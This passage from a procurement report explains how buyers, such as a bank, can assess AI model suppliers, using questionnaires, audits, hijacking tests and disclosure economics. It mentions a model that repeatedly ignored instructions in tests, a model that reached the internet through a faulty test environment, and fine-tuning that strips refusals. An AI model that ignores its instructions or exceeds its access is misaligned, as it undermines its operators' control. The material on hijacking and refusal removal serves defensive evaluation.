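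People with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing. Bot Mutiny reports that this cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also weaken refusals, so a company that customises a model for a public chatbot should retest its refusals afterwards.

Criminals can use a Chinese model to attack a bank even if the bank doesn't use one itself. Several large South Korean financial institutions were breached in September and October 2026, reportedly by an attacker whose hacking tool ran on a DeepSeek model.

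Irregular, the company that supplied Anthropic's faulty test environment, reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. The model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The ignored instructions are probably more worrying than the attack results for a company planning to let GLM-5.3 change its records.

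### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report is a rare source on how large companies use these models, because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

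Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

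The chairmen accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price, performance and flexibility. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The chairmen's own account of the market makes the warning about costs fairly plausible.

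They worry mainly about dependence. They compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They write that newer licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

DoorDash's answers suggest that the comparison is too pessimistic for most uses. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, whereas customers of a closed model can lose access when the developer retires it. Dependence is riskier for companies that need each new version, because a new version may have a more restrictive licence.

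The chairmen acknowledge that customers' information is much less likely to end up in China if a company hosts the model on American servers, IANS reports. They also cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from American models. A buyer cannot check the copying allegation by examining the weights.

The report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These are only proposals, but a bank or hospital that builds a Chinese model deep into its systems should estimate now how long removing it would take.

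A buyer may first have to find out whether it uses a Chinese model. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which became public only after an outside developer identified it. Programmers at a bank that had banned Chinese models could have been using one every day. The chairmen want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Until the law requires one, a buyer can ask for this list in its contracts.

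## A worked supplier assessment and how to weigh missing evidence

Buyers usually use a security questionnaire to collect facts such as which models a product contains. They combine the answers with audit reports, their own tests and promises in the contract. Some gaps nearly always remain, so buyers have to decide what to infer from information a supplier hasn't provided.

### Standard questionnaires

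The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) lets a supplier answer one set of questions and send the answers to many customers. Shared Assessments publishes the SIG and is a consortium that banks and audit firms formed in 2005, according to the risk-software company Rescana. The questions cover subjects such as access control, incident management, privacy and, since 2025, AI. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* (2025) announced that the latest edition would refer to ISO 42001, the AI management standard, so that customers can ask how a supplier oversees the training and monitoring of its models.

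The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) is more detailed, with 247 controls in 18 areas. One area, with 13 controls, covers the security of the model itself, including protecting its weights and defending it against hijacking by planted instructions. A companion questionnaire has 320 questions.

Bregkou also compares the matrix with other standards. ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and leaves out 5. The EU's AI Act leaves out 85, mostly because it doesn't deal with ordinary infrastructure security. A bank whose supplier has an ISO 42001 certificate could therefore spend most of its time on the other 102 controls, but it should still give the 145 some attention, because a management certificate doesn't show that each control works.

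A completed questionnaire is a company statement, but the labels in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry can make it look like more. Level 1 of the AI programme is only a self-assessment, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. Level 2 requires an ISO 42001 certificate and a pass from software that scores the answers, according to the Alliance's programme page. So even at Level 2, it seems that no outside person has to check whether a given answer is true.

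Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the programme's launch, and that Anthropic had also submitted to the registry. In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) had the heading "STAR Level 2" but contained only an ISO 42001 certificate, without Anthropic's answers.

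The matrix may be most useful as a source of questions for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that the audit's scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. That item does not mention the environments where developers test their models, and in 2026 a faulty test environment connected Claude to the internet. A bank could add test environments to the list.

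Many buyers ask for much less than this. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* cites a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, a business ethics company. Only 15% had clauses about AI in their supplier codes of conduct, and 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers. One easy improvement is to attach the completed questionnaire to the contract, so that a false answer becomes a breach.

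### How the US government sets conditions

The US government is a large enough buyer to set its own terms. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies what to demand when they buy language models. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out an executive order against "woke AI", so it covers political bias and accuracy rather than security. The memorandum's structure would work for other subjects too.

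Agencies must request at least four things from any company that offers them a language model: an acceptable use policy, a system card or similar document, user instructions, and a way to report biased answers. For sensitive uses, an agency may also ask for the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests, the model's standing instructions, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Vought discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

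The memorandum also gives agencies a way to enforce these terms. Agencies should state in the contract which requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". If a model does not comply with the rules on bias and the supplier refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. This makes the system card, which most developers publish voluntarily, part of what the customer is paying for.

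The conditions have some large gaps. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must add the new terms to an existing contract before extending it, but sooner only where practicable. Models under a free open-source licence are exempt, although agencies should still examine them before use. An agency that buys through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

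Even the US government has mostly settled for documents that suppliers write about themselves. A bank has less bargaining power, but it can copy the approach by naming the documents it needs, requiring new versions when the model changes, and reserving the right to end the contract if the supplier stops providing them.

### A bank compares three models

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to help answer customers' messages. The agent would read each message, look up balances and transactions, and draft a reply for an employee to send. It could not move money. The bank has three candidates, which are invented but resemble suppliers on the market:

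- The "reviewed" supplier hosts its own model. It has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report, and an outside evaluator with inside access has published a review of how its models behave as agents.
- The "audited" supplier also hosts its own model and has an equally good SOC 2 report, but no outside evaluator has reviewed its models.
- The "open" model has public weights, and the bank would run it on its own servers.

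The table gives the best evidence the bank could get on eight questions, with the grade of that evidence in brackets.

| Question | Reviewed supplier | Audited supplier | Open model | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see customers' data? | SOC 2 report (inside finding) | SOC 2 report (inside finding) | Security tests of the bank's servers (own test) | Changes since the audit or test |
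| How often is the agent wrong? | Trial on 500 old messages (own test) | Same trial (own test) | Same trial (own test) | Rare errors |
| Can a customer's message hijack it? | 300 planted attacks (own test) | Same attacks (own test) | Same attacks (own test) | Attacks the bank didn't think of |
| Will the bank know when the model changes? | Promise of notice (company statement) | Promise of notice (company statement) | Checksum of the file (own test) | Unannounced changes to the hosted models |
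| Will it overstep its limits in unusual situations? | Outside review (inside finding) | System card (company statement) | Government tests that others can repeat (checkable statement) | Situations nobody tested |
| Could a thief take the weights? | Claimed security level (company statement) | No evidence | Weights already public (checkable statement) | Whether the hosted suppliers' defences would work |
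| Would the bank hear of incidents? | Search of test records, seen by the reviewer (inside finding) | "No known incidents" (company statement) | The bank's own monitoring (own test) | Incidents nobody noticed |
| Will the supplier keep its promises? | Old versions of its framework (checkable statement) | Old versions of its framework (checkable statement) | Licence without a warranty (checkable statement) | What managers do under pressure |

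The two hosted suppliers have the same evidence on the first four questions, which matter most for this agent because the worst likely outcomes are that it leaks a customer's data or gives a wrong answer that an employee doesn't notice. If the audited supplier's model did clearly better in the bank's own trials, the bank should probably choose it, despite the missing review. The review would matter more if the agent could send payments, because overstepping its limits could then cost money before anyone noticed.

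The open model has the most entries in the strongest grade, but the grade measures how directly the bank can find something out, not whether the answer is good. The bank might test its own servers and find them badly secured. The open model therefore suits a bank that already runs sensitive systems well and has the staff to maintain another.

It is safer to set a minimum for each of the eight questions before reading the evidence, and to compare only the candidates that meet all of them. Adding up points across the questions would be a mistake, because a model that was easy to hijack could still come first by doing well on the other seven, and no bank should give such a model access to customers' accounts.

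If all 300 planted attacks in the hijacking test fail, the bank can be fairly confident that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, because a 1% success rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But a 0.5% success rate would produce the same result about 22% of the time, and at that rate someone who sent 500 hostile messages would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers also look for the methods that work best, while the bank's test covered only the attacks its staff had thought of.

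### Why silence might mean bad news

The audited supplier in the example has disclosed nothing about how it protects its weights. According to an old argument in economics, the bank should assume the worst.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, to get the highest price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will label it too, and so on down to the empty boxes. By the same reasoning, a box labelled "at least six apples" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

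Under this rule, a reader of Anthropic's August statement that its research had not yet sped up "by a factor of 2" would have assumed a speedup just under 2, close to METR's 1.97.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

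Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact shown. Enterprise buyers can reasonably read a long trust portal or a system card of several hundred pages the same way. They also have good reason to use a questionnaire, because it lets them choose the questions.

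### Why good suppliers also stay silent

The argument depends on conditions that AI suppliers often don't meet. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a statement for free once they have the product, as they can by counting apples or weighing a diamond. They can't check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" this way, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "Our models are safe" has the same problem. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, but a bank can't tell whether a developer left a finding out of its system card.

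Disclosure can also be expensive. According to slides by Zhu on a 1983 paper by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, managers who face such a cost disclose only news good enough to justify it. Suppose that each apple is worth $1 and a label costs $10. If unlabelled boxes sell for about $10, a seller with 15 apples does better by staying silent, because a labelled box would sell for $15 and leave only $5 after paying for the label. The same is true for every seller with fewer than about 20 apples. Their boxes hold about 10 apples on average, so $10 is the right price for an unlabelled box, even though it could be empty or contain 19 apples.

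For an AI developer, the main risk of disclosure is usually what competitors or attackers could learn. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's evidence about its research. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, so the bank should not infer much from the audited supplier's failure to publish one.

The supplier may instead have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold information that would be no use to competitors. One of his answers is that investors often can't tell whether managers have the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no news. Likewise, an AI developer that hides incidents can pass for one that never searched its test records.

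Some very good suppliers may not bother to disclose. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while restaurants slightly below the top did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. Similarly, a famous cloud company might ignore a questionnaire that a start-up would answer in full.

In practice, buyers tend to be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback, many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence. Banks get little feedback on AI suppliers because serious failures are rare, so they could easily make the same mistake.

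### How much to mark a supplier down

A short calculation can help a buyer decide how much weight to give a supplier's silence. Let *p* be the probability, before the buyer asks, that a supplier's practice on some subject is adequate, and let *d* be the probability that an adequate supplier discloses evidence of that practice. Assume for now that an inadequate supplier has no convincing evidence, so it always stays silent.

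A silent supplier is then either adequate and silent, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or inadequate, with probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is adequate is:

P(adequate | silent) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If 50 of 100 suppliers are adequate, *p* = 0.5. When *d* = 0.4, 20 of the adequate suppliers disclose and 30 don't. None of the 50 inadequate suppliers disclose, so 80 suppliers are silent, and 30 of those (37.5%) are adequate. When *d* = 0.9, only 5 adequate suppliers are silent along with the 50 inadequate ones, so the chance that a silent supplier is adequate falls to 5 in 55, or 9%.

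| Chance of adequate practice before asking | If 10% of adequate suppliers disclose | If 40% disclose | If 90% disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 29% |

Missing evidence should therefore count against a supplier mainly when good suppliers nearly always disclose it. Business customers can normally get a SOC 2 report from an established supplier, so if one refuses to share its report under a confidentiality agreement, that should count heavily against it. Few developers have had an outside evaluator review their models, so the lack of a review should hardly change the bank's opinion.

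The buyer has to estimate *d*, but can use other suppliers' behaviour to set a minimum. Ten of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, or 62.5%, published a safety framework. If only adequate companies published, at least 62.5% of adequate companies must have published. A buyer who thought that 80% of the signers managed severe risks adequately would then conclude that 17.5% were adequate but silent and 20% were inadequate. The chance that a silent signer such as Mistral was adequate would be 17.5 in 37.5, or 47%.

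Many readers would put the share of adequate companies well below 62.5%, which requires rejecting the assumption that only adequate companies published. That assumption is probably wrong. Three of the twelve frameworks METR compared had no danger thresholds, and an inadequate supplier can easily write a vague framework or answer "yes" to a questionnaire. Even a SOC 2 report can mislead if the auditor was careless.

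Suppose 90% of adequate suppliers disclose, but 60% of inadequate ones also produce a document good enough to pass. In a group of 50 adequate and 50 inadequate suppliers, 5 adequate and 20 inadequate ones stay silent. A silent supplier then has a 20% chance of being adequate, compared with 9% if no inadequate supplier disclosed. Among the suppliers that disclose, 45 are adequate and 30 are inadequate, so a supplier with a document is adequate only 60% of the time. If both kinds were equally likely to disclose, the buyer would learn nothing from silence or disclosure. The buyer learns more from both when the evidence is hard to fake, such as an inside finding.

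When a supplier hasn't published a document, a buyer can easily learn more by asking for it privately. Many reasons for not publishing a document don't apply to showing it to one customer under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose the bank has lowered its estimate that a supplier is adequate to 37.5% because the supplier published nothing. The bank then asks directly, and expects that 90% of adequate suppliers would answer and no inadequate ones would. If the supplier refuses, the estimate falls to about 6%. A small bank should be more cautious with this calculation, because a dominant supplier may refuse small customers' questions however good its practices are.

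### What a buyer can do about a gap

Limiting what the agent can reach is usually the best response, because it helps no matter what the missing evidence would have shown. In the example, the bank could let the agent read only the account of the customer whose message it is answering. If that customer hijacks the agent, the most it can reveal is the customer's own balance, whereas an agent that can search a million accounts could reveal other people's.

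The bank's ordinary software should enforce this limit by giving the agent a login that works for one account and expires within minutes. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call a model's own safety mechanisms, such as its refusals, the "first line of security boundary enforcement". The Alliance's auditors are supposed to inspect these mechanisms, but the bank's 300 attacks can't show that the mechanisms will always work.

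The bank can keep testing after launch by creating a few fake customer accounts that no genuine message should lead the agent to open. If details from one of them appear in a draft reply, the limit has failed, and the bank can switch the agent off before a real customer is harmed. It should also repeat its trials whenever the model changes.

That requires notice, which the bank has to negotiate. Thirty days' notice is of little use if the old version is withdrawn on the first day, so the contract should let the bank keep the old version until the notice period ends. The contract also needs a careful definition of an incident. A clause covering only breaches of the bank's own data would not have required Anthropic to report any of its four test incidents. The bank could ask to be told of any case in which the model it uses accessed a system without permission.

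Grossman's paper suggests a further term. Buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace proof of quality. Buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers only a partial warranty. The bank could similarly ask for compensation if its data leaks from the supplier's servers, and treat a refusal as a bad sign. A refusal to cover hijacking would be weaker evidence, because Grossman assumes that the risk of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas hijacking risk also depends on how the bank set up the agent.

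Keeping a second supplier ready helps when the missing evidence is about the future, such as whether managers will keep their promises. The bank can run its 500 old messages through the second model every few months and design the agent so that the bank can switch models within days. It should also check that the two suppliers don't share a cloud provider or an underlying model, since a failure in either could disable both.

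The bank should decline if none of this would contain the harm. An agent that sends payments to new recipients is a likely case. Limiting the size of each payment would help, but a hijacked agent could make many small ones, and the bank might not recover the money. If the supplier also refused to discuss its hijacking tests in private, the bank would do better to keep an employee in charge of payments for now. It can tell the supplier which evidence would change its decision. If several banks ask for the same evidence, the supplier can prepare it once for all of them, and it will lose more than one sale if it stays silent.
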